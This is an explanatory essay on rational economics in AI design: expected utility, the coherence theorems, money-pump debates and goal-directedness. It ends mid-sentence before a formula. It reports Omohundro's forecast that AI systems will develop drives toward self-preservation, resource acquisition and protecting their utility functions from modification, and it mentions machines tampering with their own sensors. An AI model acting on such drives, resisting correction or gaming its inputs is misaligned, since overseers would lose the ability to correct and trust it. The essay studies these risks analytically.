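# Rational economics as a basis for beneficial AI and shared decision making

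## What rational economics means for AI design

Rational choice theory is the part of economics that describes how an agent, such as a person, firm or machine, would act if all its choices fitted a single set of goals and beliefs. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers adopted it as a standard way to describe what an intelligent machine does. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro has argued since 2007 that the theory also shows where advanced AI will be dangerous and what designers can do about it.

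### The basic concepts

An outcome is a way things may turn out after an action. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The numbers represent what the agent prefers and how much of one thing it would give up for another. They need not stand for money or pleasure.

Agents seldom know which outcome will follow, so they also need beliefs. A prior is the set of probabilities an agent holds before it sees the evidence. The agent then updates these probabilities using Bayes' rule. It multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of seeing the evidence if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

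Expected utility combines goals and beliefs. It is the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *a* is an action, *o* an outcome, P(o | a) the probability of that outcome given the action, and U(o) the utility of that outcome. A rational agent is a system that chooses the action with the highest expected utility given its beliefs. This definition allows any goal, so a machine whose only goal is to win chess games can be as rational as one whose goal is to cure disease. A machine can also be rational while holding false beliefs. It does not have to store a table of utilities, as long as it behaves as if it had one.

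When several agents interact, a Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one of them better off, by its own utility function, and none worse off. An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each agent, from which no agent can gain by changing its own choice alone. *Creating a Cooperative Future* (Omohundro, 2009) uses driving as an example. Everyone driving on the right is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the left.

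An equilibrium can also be worse for everyone than another available outcome. Suppose two neighbouring towns can each pay $100,000 towards a shared radar, and each payment is worth $60,000 to each town. If both pay, each comes out $20,000 ahead. But a town that pays spends $100,000 to get $60,000 back, whatever the other town does. In equilibrium, therefore, neither pays, although a switch to both paying would be a Pareto improvement.

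### A worked decision: missile defence

Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational*, asks the reader to imagine designing the weapon control of Iron Dome, Israel's missile defence system. The goal "Prevent incoming missiles from causing harm" is not sufficient, because interceptions sometimes fail and always cost money. Each interception takes two interceptor missiles at $50,000 apiece, while the incoming missile may have cost a few hundred dollars and may be about to land in an empty field. The system therefore has to weigh the expected damage against the $100,000 cost of interception.

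Omohundro gives no damage figures, so every probability and damage figure from here on is hypothetical. Suppose a missile does $600,000 of damage if it lands in the town and none if it lands in the fields, and an interception succeeds 90% of the time. The system's prior is a 10% chance that a given missile will reach the town. Holding fire then has an expected cost of 10% of $600,000, or $60,000. Intercepting costs $100,000 plus 10% of that $60,000, because one interception in ten fails. Its expected cost is therefore $106,000, so the rational action is to hold fire.

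Now the radar reports a steep track. Suppose that 90% of the missiles that reach the town fly such a track, and 10% of those that land in the fields do. Bayes' rule multiplies 0.1 by 0.9 for the town and 0.9 by 0.1 for the fields. Both products are 0.09, so when they are rescaled to sum to 1, the chance of a hit on the town is 50%, and the decision reverses.

| | Chance of hitting the town | Expected cost of holding fire | Expected cost of intercepting |
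|---|---|---|---|
| Before the radar report | 10% | $60,000 | $106,000 |
| After the radar report | 50% | $300,000 | $130,000 |

With these figures the two costs are equal at a probability of about 18.5%, and above that the system should fire.

Scarcity can change the decision again. Suppose the battery has only one pair of interceptors left, and there is an even chance that a second missile, with an expected damage of $1,000,000, will arrive before the battery can reload. Firing at the present missile saves 90% of $300,000 and costs $100,000, a net gain of $170,000. Keeping the pair for the second missile has an expected net gain of half of $800,000 ($900,000 less $100,000), or $400,000, so the system should let the present missile through.

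Whether the system intercepts depends on what its designer counted as damage. If the utility function counts the house but not the people inside, a system that calculates correctly will not spend $100,000 on an interception to protect a $20,000 house, even when the house is occupied and certain to be hit.

For a machine that acts many times over, Omohundro writes the rule in a general form. At each time step *t*, out of *N*, the machine receives a sensory input S_t and takes an action A_t. Its utility function covers the whole sequence of inputs, and its prior gives the probability of each sequence for each series of actions. The rational action at step *t* is

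A_t = argmax Σ U(S_1, …, S_N) × P(S_1, …, S_N | A_1, …, A_N)

where "argmax" means the action that makes the sum largest. The sum runs over all the inputs that could still come. Past inputs and actions keep their actual values, and later actions are the ones the same rule would pick. Learning needs no term of its own: only sequences that begin with what the machine has already sensed enter the sum, and this has the same effect as updating by Bayes' rule. The number of possible futures grows exponentially with *N*, so a real machine can only approximate the formula. One oddity is that utility attaches to what the machine senses and not to the state of the world. A machine that could tamper with its own sensors might do well by the formula and badly by its designer. Omohundro concedes that there are "subtleties" once a system can sense and modify its own structure.

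### How the theory entered AI

In 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the modern theory of expected utility, which covers gambles whose probabilities the agent knows. Leonard Savage extended it in 1954 to agents who must supply their own probabilities, and Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann gave a version in 1963 that handles both cases. The slides *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2014), from Omohundro's think tank Self-Aware Systems, list these three works as the sources of their account of rational decision making. Omohundro's *Minds Making Minds* (2011) stresses that von Neumann also shaped the architecture of modern computers and did early work on AI.

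Much early AI research on planning gave the machine a goal that it either reached or missed, instead of having it maximise expected utility. Allen Newell, one of the founders of the field, proposed in 1982 that one could predict a machine's behaviour from its knowledge, goals and available actions without looking at its program. His principle was that an agent will select an action if it knows the action will lead to one of its goals. In missile defence, this rule would have the battery fire at anything it could hit, even when the interception costs more than it saves.

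The computer scientist Michael Wellman pointed out that gap in *The Economic Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, a short position paper from September 1995. An economic approach, he wrote, rests on three premises: that the basic problem is how to allocate resources, that it is useful to model behaviour as rational, and that one must consider how authority and activity may be spread over many agents. He admitted that the first premise is close to a tautology, since doing one thing always means not doing another with the same time and equipment. It is useful because it forces the designer to state trade-offs, which all-or-nothing goals hide. The last pair of interceptors is an example of what he calls opportunity cost.

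Wellman thought AI and economics had similar ideas of rationality. Newell's principle and the economists' both treat it as coherence between what an agent knows, what it wants and what it does, though economists also include degrees of belief and preference. He claimed only that economics helped to formulate AI's questions and offered techniques to start from, not that it had the answers. He cited the new textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, as a sign that these ideas had become established in AI, because rationality and resource allocation appear throughout it. Omohundro cites the same book as evidence that AI has adopted the economic view, along with Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that no computer could run in full.

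Twenty years later, the connection was familiar enough for *Science* to publish a review of it. *Economic reasoning and artificial intelligence* (Parkes and Wellman, 2015) describes AI as an attempt to build rational agents that perceive the world around them and act to advance specified goals. David Parkes, a computer scientist at Harvard, told the university's engineering school (SEAS) that AI and economics share a language of "utility, probability, and reasoning about others". The school's article introduced the paper with the idea that people may not always decide rationally, but well-conceived algorithms do. Being rational doesn't make an algorithm well conceived, though, since the battery that ignores the people in the house is also rational.

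### Omohundro's programme

The economists used rationality as a convenient assumption about people, and Wellman used it as a guide to design. Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, used it to forecast the behaviour of machines that can rewrite their own programs. He argues that their behaviour can be foreseen even after many generations of revision, because self-improvement leads them towards the kind of agent that von Neumann described. A machine that wastes resources, judged by its own goals, has a reason to remove the cause of the waste. If every revision reduces waste in this way, an observer can predict something about the eventual design without knowing the original one.

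Omohundro derives four drives from the end point: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. Each is a tendency that serves almost any goal an agent may have. He expects their effects to range from new inventions to behaviour he compares with that of human psychopaths. The following year, in "The Basic AI Drives", Omohundro (2008) added that trying to stop or limit self-improvement would probably not be viable, and that people should channel it towards good ends instead.

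The 2013 missile-defence essay reaches the same forecast with a different argument. There the pressure comes from the designers, who have strong reason to build a system that does not contradict itself because lives are at stake. Omohundro relies on a result from economics that an agent must sometimes behave inconsistently if no utility function fits its choices. In coherence arguments, that result becomes the claim that such inconsistency leads to losses. To account for limited computing power, he uses the term "rationally-shaped system" for the machine that a fully rational designer would choose within that limit. He writes that weak systems may be unable to act on their drives but will be driven to gain resources and improve themselves until they can.

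Both routes are arguments from incentives rather than from observations of self-improving machines, which did not exist when he wrote. Missile defence is also a favourable example for the theory, because one organisation sets the goal and much of the damage can be measured in money. A designer with a vaguer task may feel far less pressure to use a consistent utility function, and may not know how to write one.

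In 2007 Omohundro named two ways to influence the outcome this forecast describes: the design of the initial systems and the social context in which they operate. The first is possible because people can choose a system's goals independently of its intelligence, according to Self-Aware Systems' *Positive Intelligent Technologies*. Goals that look simple warrant distrust because they give rise to drives nobody intended. For the social context, Omohundro proposed in 2009 a set of social contracts among people and AI systems, which the participants themselves would enforce. The contracts would have to withstand malice, accidents, collusion and deception, and they would preserve values such as human rights and property rights.

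His emphasis has since moved from goals to constraints. In the notice for a May 2023 talk, Omohundro called existing methods of aligning AI with human values important but too "soft" to give "hard" guarantees. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), he and the physicist Max Tegmark proposed secure hardware that permits an action only if it complies with a formal specification, an arrangement they call a provable contract. In *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro presents such contracts as a successor to legal liability, which he expects to fail against systems that can hide their origins and act strategically. He continued this work in *Provable AI Safety* (2026), a talk posted in February by the Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars, a monthly online series. This later work uses economics mainly to describe the adversary, a rational agent that will look for any gap in its limits that serves its goals. The limits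 therefore have to hold against deliberate search.

Biographical summaries also credit Omohundro with using rational economics for collaborative modelling and shared decision making. According to his biography on the website of the radio programme Coast to Coast AM, he started a company, Possibility Research, to develop software that would improve programming, decision making, contracts and governance. This describes an aim, and his writings on the subject are also proposals. In an August 2020 article, Omohundro described "personal AIs", trusted agents that would model their owners' values, beliefs and goals and act for them. They would allow what he calls semantic voting, in which citizens express ideas and preferences in real time instead of at rare elections. He thought simple versions were feasible immediately and powerful ones within a few years. A year earlier, he had told the Argentinian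 newspaper *El Cronista* that AI might help politicians by providing richer economic models, correcting for their biases, optimising policies for a desired effect and predicting how other parties would respond.

Omohundro's published work sets out principles, but not a working system in which several parties build a shared model or reach a joint decision. For procedures, he recommends methods developed by others: approval voting, liquid democracy (in which voters delegate their votes), and quadratic voting, the work of Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl.

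### Predicting agents, building one, and making rules for many

Omohundro's programme uses the theory in three ways, each of which relies on different assumptions. Prediction depends most on empirical facts, because his forecast about drives holds only to the extent that real machines approximate rational agents. If their preferences turn out to be unstable, or if no utility function fits them, the forecast is unsupported, even if the mathematics is sound.

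The designer of a single system does not need the forecast. Expected utility gives a standard for judging one design against another, so Iron Dome's engineers would have reason to compare expected costs even if no machine ever became rational by itself. They need a utility function worth maximising and a way to compute with it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, the economist Naudé (2023) poses two questions for anyone building such agents: which decision theory to follow and how to implement it. Stuart Russell, the textbook's co-author, sees an earlier problem in specifying the objective. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he calls the rational agent with a given objective AI's "standard model" and judges it unworkable as a basis for further progress, because people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly. He keeps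 the economic framework but makes the machine uncertain about the objective it should serve.

Economists call writing rules for agents the designer doesn't control mechanism design. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns what participants report into a decision and payments. In *Market-Oriented Approaches to Multiagent Systems*, Radhakrishnan, Sandholm and Wellman treat every agent as self-interested and autonomous, so the designer may pursue a social goal but cannot assume that the agents share it. They argue that this approach makes it possible to build systems that work efficiently even when separate designers built the agents.

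A rule can make it safe for the two towns to cooperate without changing either town's utility function. Suppose each town votes yes or no on the radar, and both pay if both vote yes, but neither pays otherwise. Voting yes then never leaves a town worse off than voting no, and if both vote yes, each gains $20,000. The rule needs someone who can make both towns pay once they have agreed. Among machines that can hide and copy themselves, enforcing the agreement is harder than designing the rule, which is why Omohundro is interested in proofs and secure hardware.

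## Why consistent choice is said to require a utility function

Prediction, design and rule-making all start from an agent whose choices fit a utility function. The case for expecting such agents rests on a theorem and an argument. The theorem is that preferences meeting certain conditions always fit some utility function. The argument is that an agent whose preferences break those conditions can end up paying money and getting nothing in return. Nobody disputes the theorem, but philosophers and AI researchers dispute the argument, which Omohundro's forecast about self-improving machines depends on.

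### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern started from an agent's preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a known probability for each, such as a one-in-two chance of $3 million and otherwise nothing. A certain outcome is a lottery with only one entry. The theorem is that an agent's preferences fit the maximisation of expected utility if, and only if, they satisfy four axioms. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, gives the axioms in a form close to this:

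- Completeness: for any two lotteries X and Y, the agent prefers X, prefers Y, or is exactly indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, it finds X at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers pX + (1 − p)Z to pY + (1 − p)Z, for any lottery Z and any probability p between 0 and 1. Here pX + (1 − p)Z means a lottery that gives X with probability p and otherwise Z.
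- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then a gamble between X and Z is better than Y when the chance of X is high enough, short of certainty, and worse than Y when that chance is low enough, short of zero.

The axioms allow an observer to construct the utility function. Suppose a person may win $3 million, $1 million or nothing. The observer gives the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0, then finds the chance of $3 million that the person considers exactly as good as $1 million for certain. Continuity and completeness guarantee that such a chance exists. If it is 80%, then $1 million has a utility of 0.8. Because of independence, the observer can replace $1 million with that 80% gamble in any larger lottery without changing the person's preferences. Every lottery then reduces to a single overall chance of winning $3 million, which is its expected utility.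 Only the scale is arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, leaves all the choices unchanged.

People often break the independence axiom. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022) describes someone who prefers $1 million for certain to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, because the gamble might leave them with nothing. The same person prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, since either option might leave them with nothing. The second pair of options is the first pair with every chance of winning multiplied by two-thirds, so under independence the two choices should match. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that U($1m) is more than half of U($3m). Multiplying both sides by two-thirds makes the two-in-three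 chance of $1 million the better option, which contradicts the second choice. No utility function fits both choices, even though they look reasonable.

Thornley points out that losses and exploitation do not appear in the theorem. It shows what follows if an agent satisfies the axioms, but not whether any person or machine satisfies them.

### When nobody supplies the probabilities

Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, contrasts roulette, where the odds are known, with a horse race, where they are not and people may reasonably disagree about which horse will win. He says that most real decisions resemble the race.

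Savage extended von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem from gambles with known probabilities, such as a roulette wheel, to gambles without them, such as a horse race. He derived the probabilities from the agent's preferences between acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. An agent that prefers getting $100 if the favourite wins to getting $100 if the outsider wins treats the favourite as more likely to win. If the agent's preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, all such comparisons fit one set of probabilities, and the agent maximises expected utility under those probabilities.

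Anscombe and Aumann used the wheel to measure beliefs about the race. If an agent is indifferent between winning $100 if the favourite comes first and winning $100 on a wheel with a 40% chance, its probability for the favourite is 40%. Their theorem applies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms to two-stage gambles, in which the prize for each horse's victory is a ticket for the wheel. It also requires the agent to rank the prizes the same way whichever horse wins, and Savage makes a similar assumption. This assumption can fail when the state of the world changes what a prize is worth. For example, an umbrella is worth more when it rains.

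The economist Daniel Ellsberg found a case in which many people's choices fit no set of probabilities. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet $100 on red than on black, which suggests they think red is more likely. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Yellow wins both bets, so the second preference makes sense only if they think black is more likely than red. Gustafsson treats the pattern as irrational. A defender could answer that these people dislike unknown odds and are not confused about probabilities.

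### Money pumps and sure-loss bets

In a money pump, an agent accepts a series of trades one by one and ends up paying for something it could have kept for free. In Gustafsson's example, set in 1955, a university offers a job candidate a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A). The candidate prefers A to an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) because A has more prestige, and prefers B to an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C) for the same reason. But the candidate prefers C to A, because the $1,000 difference in pay matters more than the prestige. The candidate therefore pays the dean $20 to swap A for C, then $20 to swap C for B, then $20 to swap B for A. This leaves the candidate with the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the trades.

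A candidate who knows the whole list of offers can escape this version. Working backwards, they see that taking B will lead them back to A with less money, so they stop at C. Gustafsson therefore constructs a pump that works against foresight. The dean announces three offers, and the dealing ends as soon as the candidate accepts one:

1. Pay $20 and keep A.
2. Swap A for B, free of charge.
3. Swap A for C, free of charge.

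A candidate who refuses all three offers keeps A and pays nothing. But at the third offer they would take C, which they prefer to A. The second offer is therefore really a choice between B and C, and they would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between A less $20 and B. As long as $20 is too little to outweigh their preference for A over B, they pay it to keep a contract they already had. Gustafsson raises the price above $1,000,000 with a longer list of such offers.

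A person who breaks independence faces similar trouble. Suppose they hold a ticket with a one-in-three chance of winning $3 million. To win, they need a wheel with a two-in-three chance of success to come up in their favor, and then they must win a coin toss. They know that if the wheel succeeds, a bookmaker will offer them $1 million for certain in place of the toss, and that they will accept because by then they will prefer the certain million. Today, however, they prefer the one-in-three chance of $3 million to the two-in-three chance of $1 million that this swap would give them. So they pay the bookmaker now to withdraw the later offer, although they could have refused it for free.

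Both examples assume that a choice should depend only on what the agent can still get, a principle that Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability. Without it, the candidate could decide at the start to refuse every offer, and so keep A. Gustafsson also holds that it doesn't matter whether anyone is likely to meet such a dean, because he is asking which preferences are rational, but the likelihood matters a great deal for forecasting how machines will behave.

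Inconsistent beliefs lead an agent to accept bets that together guarantee a loss. Suppose an agent gives a horse a 60% chance of winning and a 50% chance of not winning. It will consider $60 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the horse wins, and $50 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if it doesn't. A bookmaker sells it both tickets for $110. Exactly one ticket pays, so the agent loses $10 whatever happens. If the two probabilities added up to less than 100%, the bookmaker would buy the tickets from the agent instead. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. An agent is vulnerable to a Dutch book if and only if its beliefs violate the axioms of probability.

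A similar result holds for updating on evidence. In the missile-defence example, the system gave an 18% chance to a steep track on the radar, and its prior implied a 50% chance of a hit on the town if the track was steep. Suppose the system breaks Bayes' rule and would instead put the chance of a hit at 70% after seeing a steep track. Before the radar reading arrives, the system sells a bookmaker a ticket for $50 that pays $100 if the missile hits the town. The sale is cancelled unless the track is steep. If the track is steep, the system now values the ticket at $70 and buys it back at that price, losing $20. To make the loss certain, the bookmaker adds a side bet in which the system wins $16.40 if the track is steep and loses $3.60 if it isn't, which are fair odds at 18%. The system then loses $3.60 overall whether or not the track is steep.

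These betting results constrain only an agent's beliefs. An agent with flawless probabilities may still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

### From avoidable losses to convergence

In his 2007 talk, Omohundro said that von Neumann, Savage, Anscombe and Aumann had all begun with a list of axioms that a rational person should accept. An AI system that came about in some complicated way has no obvious reason to obey such a list. He thought it much stronger to show that violating the axioms leads to losses, and he rebuilt the theory on that basis.

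His argument starts from the resources a system uses to compute, build or do anything else, which are space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work). Having more of these helps with almost any goal. He calls anything that uses up a system's resources with no benefit by the system's own standards a "vulnerability". His example is a traveller who would rather be in San Francisco than Palo Alto, in Berkeley than San Francisco, and in Palo Alto than Berkeley. This traveller burns fuel driving in circles, even if nobody else sets up the trip.

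Omohundro distinguishes choices with known outcomes, known odds and partial information, and claims that a system with no vulnerability in any of them must behave as a rational economic agent. A self-improving system has an incentive to remove waste, so it will search its own design for vulnerabilities, including ones it has never encountered. Repeated revision therefore pushes it towards the same kind of agent, whether it starts as a neural network, an evolutionary algorithm or a theorem-prover.

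In his account, such machines differ from animals because they search for untested weaknesses. He recalls a bird that attacked its own reflection in the shiny bumper of his family's car for hours every day for a month. The bird's ancestors had never encountered bumpers, so evolution had not removed the weakness. Because the machines search for such weaknesses, he expects *Homo economicus*, the economists' perfectly rational person, to describe AI better than it describes people.

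However, fixing such a loop has drawbacks, even for a system that can rewrite itself at will. To break the loop, the travelling system must give up one of its three preferences. If it builds a successor that prefers Berkeley to Palo Alto, that successor will burn fuel to get from Palo Alto to Berkeley. By the present system's standards, this wastes fuel to reach a worse place. The system has to weigh that waste against the waste in the loop, and if it rarely has the chance to drive in circles, it may do better to leave the loop alone. Human organisations tolerate such loops. Many successful companies decide by majority vote, even though a board of three directors voting this way can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X when each director has a consistent ranking.

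The strength of the incentive to repair a weakness therefore depends on how often the weakness causes a loss. This is compatible with Omohundro's statement that the systems will try to eliminate as many vulnerabilities as possible. His claim that a system without vulnerabilities must have a utility function is stronger, because he presents it as a theorem.

### Agents with gaps in their preferences

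Other writers on AI safety took up the claim. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2019) uses circular taxi rides to show that inconsistent preferences lead an agent to waste resources. He adds that an agent must have consistently ordered preferences to avoid such circles, but that this doesn't determine whether it should prefer Berkeley or San Francisco. He describes the result as one of "a large family of coherence theorems".

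Thornley reviewed the theorems that writers cite under this name and concluded that none proves the claim. Savage's theorem and von Neumann and Morgenstern's start from axioms and do not mention losses. The Dutch book results concern losses but cover only beliefs. The complete class theorem comes closest. It shows that a policy for acting on observations avoids being needlessly worse than another policy exactly when it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

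Thornley traces the error to Omohundro's 2007 paper, which ignored completeness and so assumed that the absence of cycles was enough for a full ranking. An agent that has no preference between most things has no cycles, but it has no full ranking either. Completeness is a substantive requirement even though an agent offered X or Y must choose something, because there are two ways to lack a preference. A small bonus reveals the difference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will take whichever pot gains an extra dollar. The same person, offered a Fabergé egg or their long-lost wedding album, may be unable to rank the two, and adding a dollar to the egg may not change that. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. A single utility function cannot represent it, because if the egg and the album had equal utilities, an extra dollar would make the egg preferable.

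An agent with gaps can lose money. Suppose it holds the egg and accepts a swap for the album, since it prefers neither. For the same reason, it then swaps the album for the egg less a dollar, and ends up a dollar poorer. But unlike the job candidate, it had no preference that led it to make either trade. To avoid the loss, Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the egg, the agent then refuses the egg less a dollar and keeps the album.

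He also argues that the policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it plans ahead. Suppose the agent can take A now or move on to a later choice between B and C. It will move on only if at least one of these is no worse than A. If B is worse than A, the policy rules out B and leaves C. Choosing C would go against the agent's preferences only if C were worse than B. But then C would also be worse than A, and an agent that planned ahead would not have moved on.

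Gustafsson had defended completeness a year before Thornley's article. He accepts that the simple pump doesn't force the agent to lose. But an agent that makes both trades has paid for something it could have kept, which he considers irrational. He argues that if a series of choices is irrational, at least one choice in it must be irrational, because an agent makes only one choice at a time. This leads him to a rule of precaution, under which an agent should not swap the egg for the album if it may then end up with the egg less a dollar and the other possible result is no better than that. He then uses the rule to build another pump against agents with gaps in their preferences.

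Thornley and Gustafsson disagree about whether an agent may take its past choices into account. Under Thornley's policy, an agent choosing between the album and the egg less a dollar must check whether it earlier turned down the egg without the one-dollar loss. Decision-Tree Separability rules out that check because the earlier option is no longer available. Gustafsson defends the principle as a requirement of rationality, whereas Thornley is asking what advanced machines will do. A machine can follow the policy simply by keeping a record of what it has refused, and it loses nothing by doing so, so Thornley has the better argument about machines. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, go further and think that such policies cast doubt on the principle even as a standard of rationality. They report that many decision theorists require only that an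 agent's preferences be "coherently extendible", meaning that the gaps could be filled without contradiction.

If completeness fails, much of the remaining structure becomes doubtful too, because Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms all assume it.

| Condition | Argument from losses | Does the argument assume completeness? |
|---|---|---|
| No cycles of strict preference | Money pump that works against foresight | No |
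| Completeness | Pump based on the rule of precaution | Not applicable |
| Transitivity | Money pump | Yes |
| Independence | Money pump | Yes |
| Continuity | Argument that falls short of a sure loss | Yes |

The independence axiom shows why the assumption matters. The bookmaker profits from someone who has opposite preferences in the two pairs of lotteries. An agent that prefers the certain million in the first pair but has a gap in its preferences over the second also breaks the axiom, yet it has no opposite preferences for the bookmaker to exploit. The argument for continuity is weaker still. An agent that will always pay a penny to reduce the risk of a catastrophe, however improbable, breaks continuity, but it gets a lower risk for its penny.

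Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied to Thornley in the comments with a theorem. It uses a function that gives the amount of money an agent would pay to move from any state of the world to any other. If an exploiter cannot profit by leading the agent through a series of states and back to the first, the agent's preferences cannot be cyclic. Shah granted that his function assumes completeness, because it gives an amount for every pair of states. Thornley answered that the theorem rules out only cycles. They eventually agreed on the mathematics but differed over whether earlier writers had made a mistake or had just left an assumption unstated, as people often do when they put a theorem into plain English.

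None of this shows that future machines will have gaps in their preferences. Thornley's result is that the threat of exploitation gives them little reason to fill any gaps they have, and some researchers want to deliberately design systems with gaps. The policy may also narrow an agent's behaviour over time, because each refusal rules out everything worse than the refused option. After many refusals the agent has fewer choices left, and an observer may struggle to distinguish it from an agent with a complete ranking.

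### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

Knowing that an agent satisfies every axiom may not be enough to predict what it will do. Shah and others have pointed out that any behaviour maximises some utility function if the function may depend on the whole history of the world. One such function assigns 1 to every history in which the agent behaves exactly as it actually did, and 0 to all others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that even an "agent" that does nothing fits a utility function in this way.

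The same method makes the circling traveller rational. If the traveller assigns high utility to being in San Francisco on Monday, Berkeley on Tuesday and Palo Alto on Wednesday, then the trip spends fuel on something the traveller values, and there is no vulnerability to repair. Omohundro's general formula in the missile-defence essay allows this interpretation because its utility function covers the machine's whole sequence of sensory inputs.

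Money-pump arguments also have to stop people from escaping by describing outcomes more finely. The job candidate might object that "A less $20, when I could have had A for free" is a different outcome from "A less $20", and a worse one than B. Gustafsson replies that if people could divide outcomes as finely as they liked, no series of choices would count as irrational. He therefore treats two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. This requires a judgement about which goals make sense, which the axioms do not provide.

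The theory can predict behaviour again once it is combined with an assumption about what the agent cares about. Suppose the traveller's utility depends only on the city where the day ends and the fuel left in the tank. A drive that ends where it began then only wastes fuel, so an observer can predict that a rational traveller will not make it. Omohundro's forecast similarly assumes that the system's goals concern results in the world that more resources would help bring about. This is plausible for many goals, but it is a claim about the goals that real machines will have, so evidence for it has to come from how people build and train them. Shah told Thornley that coherence theorems alone cannot establish the risk from AI, and that one must also argue that AI will be goal-directed. He thinks there are plausible arguments of other kinds for that.

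Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that the theorems do bear on this question. She defines goal-directed behaviour as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely, and claims that coherence arguments imply a force towards it. This force may be weak, or other forces may outweigh it, so her claim is easier to defend than Omohundro's convergence, but it also predicts less until someone measures the force's strength.

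In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) propose a measure that limits which utility functions count. They call a policy goal-directed if it looks like a near-optimal way to pursue a randomly chosen reward, especially a sparse one that rewards only a few states. Their score is the ratio of how likely the policy would be if it were derived from such a reward to how likely it would be under a less goal-directed method, such as picking a policy at random. Any behaviour can be made to look rational with a function that rewards the agent for each thing it happens to do, but that function is the opposite of sparse, so it doesn't count as evidence of goal-directedness.

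Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 small artificial worlds, with ten states and four actions in their main case, and trained a classifier to tell random policies from reward-seeking ones. The most useful clue was how often a policy stayed in the same state. Policies with high scores did this less and reached more of the other states, which earlier research associates with seeking power. Xu and Rivera then fine-tuned two versions of the language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems. The training signal came from one word fragment per text in one version and from every fragment in the other. A classifier using the model's internal activity could separate the two versions, and it still worked on a second set of problems, with an accuracy above 70% in some tests. The artificial worlds show that one can give "maximises a utility function" a testable meaning. The language-model experiment is weaker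 evidence, because a model trained on a sparse signal need not be pursuing a goal.

### Agents inside the world they model

The theorems also describe an agent that knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, which researchers call logical omniscience. This agent stands outside the world it makes decisions about. Real machines meet neither condition. An agent that is part of its own environment is called an embedded agent.

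The definition of π settles whether its millionth decimal digit is even, so an agent that knew all the consequences of its beliefs would give that statement a probability of 0 or 1. A machine that hasn't calculated the digit might sensibly say 50%, and a bookmaker who has calculated it can win money from the machine every time. But Gustafsson requires that an exploiter know nothing the agent doesn't, because losing to someone better informed need not be a sign of irrationality. A bookmaker who also hasn't calculated the digit can't be sure of a profit. The machine therefore departs from the ideal without being exploitable in Gustafsson's sense, and the threat of losses gives it no reason to change. It could calculate the digit, but calculation uses resources, and for many utility functions finding the best choice takes more computation than any machine can perform.

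Self-reference causes a different difficulty. Expected utility requires P(*o* | *a*), the probability of an outcome *o* given an action *a*, for every action the agent might take. This is usually defined as the probability that *a* and *o* both happen, divided by the probability that *a* happens. An embedded agent can in principle study its own program and work out what it will do. If it becomes certain that it will not fire the interceptor, the probability of firing is zero, and the formula divides by zero. The agent then cannot calculate what would happen if it fired, which it needs to know to decide whether holding fire is right. An agent outside the world avoids the problem because its actions are free inputs to the model instead of events within it.

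The idealisation does little harm for many present-day programs. A route planner receives a question, computes for a limited time and stops. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that such tools cannot want control over their surroundings, because they do not represent themselves as existing in the world. Omohundro's forecast instead concerns a system that understands its own workings and rewrites them. Gustafsson's money-pump arguments hold the agent's preferences fixed from the first offer to the last, but a self-improving system can change its preferences between offers. Predicting these changes requires assuming that the system judges each revision by the preferences it has at the time and that these preferences survive the revision.

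In the abstract of "The Basic AI Drives", Omohundro (2007) argued that almost all systems will protect their utility functions from modification, though exceptional ones will want to change them. He also claimed only that systems will strive to "approximate" rational economic behaviour. This weaker forecast of approximate rationality is compatible with an embedded machine that cannot know every consequence of its beliefs, but it predicts less, because two machines can approximate the same ideal and make different mistakes.

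## Approximate rationality in theory and in current AI models

Predicting approximately rational behaviour requires explaining how a machine with limited computing power falls short of full rationality. Omohundro starts from the calculation that a fully rational machine would perform, shows that it requires too much computing power, and asks what a rational designer would build instead. Other researchers have since measured how closely existing AI models' answers fit a utility function.

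### The formula for rational action and its cost

The missile-defence example introduced Omohundro's formula in a short form. Written out in full, with R_t for the rational action at time step *t*, it is

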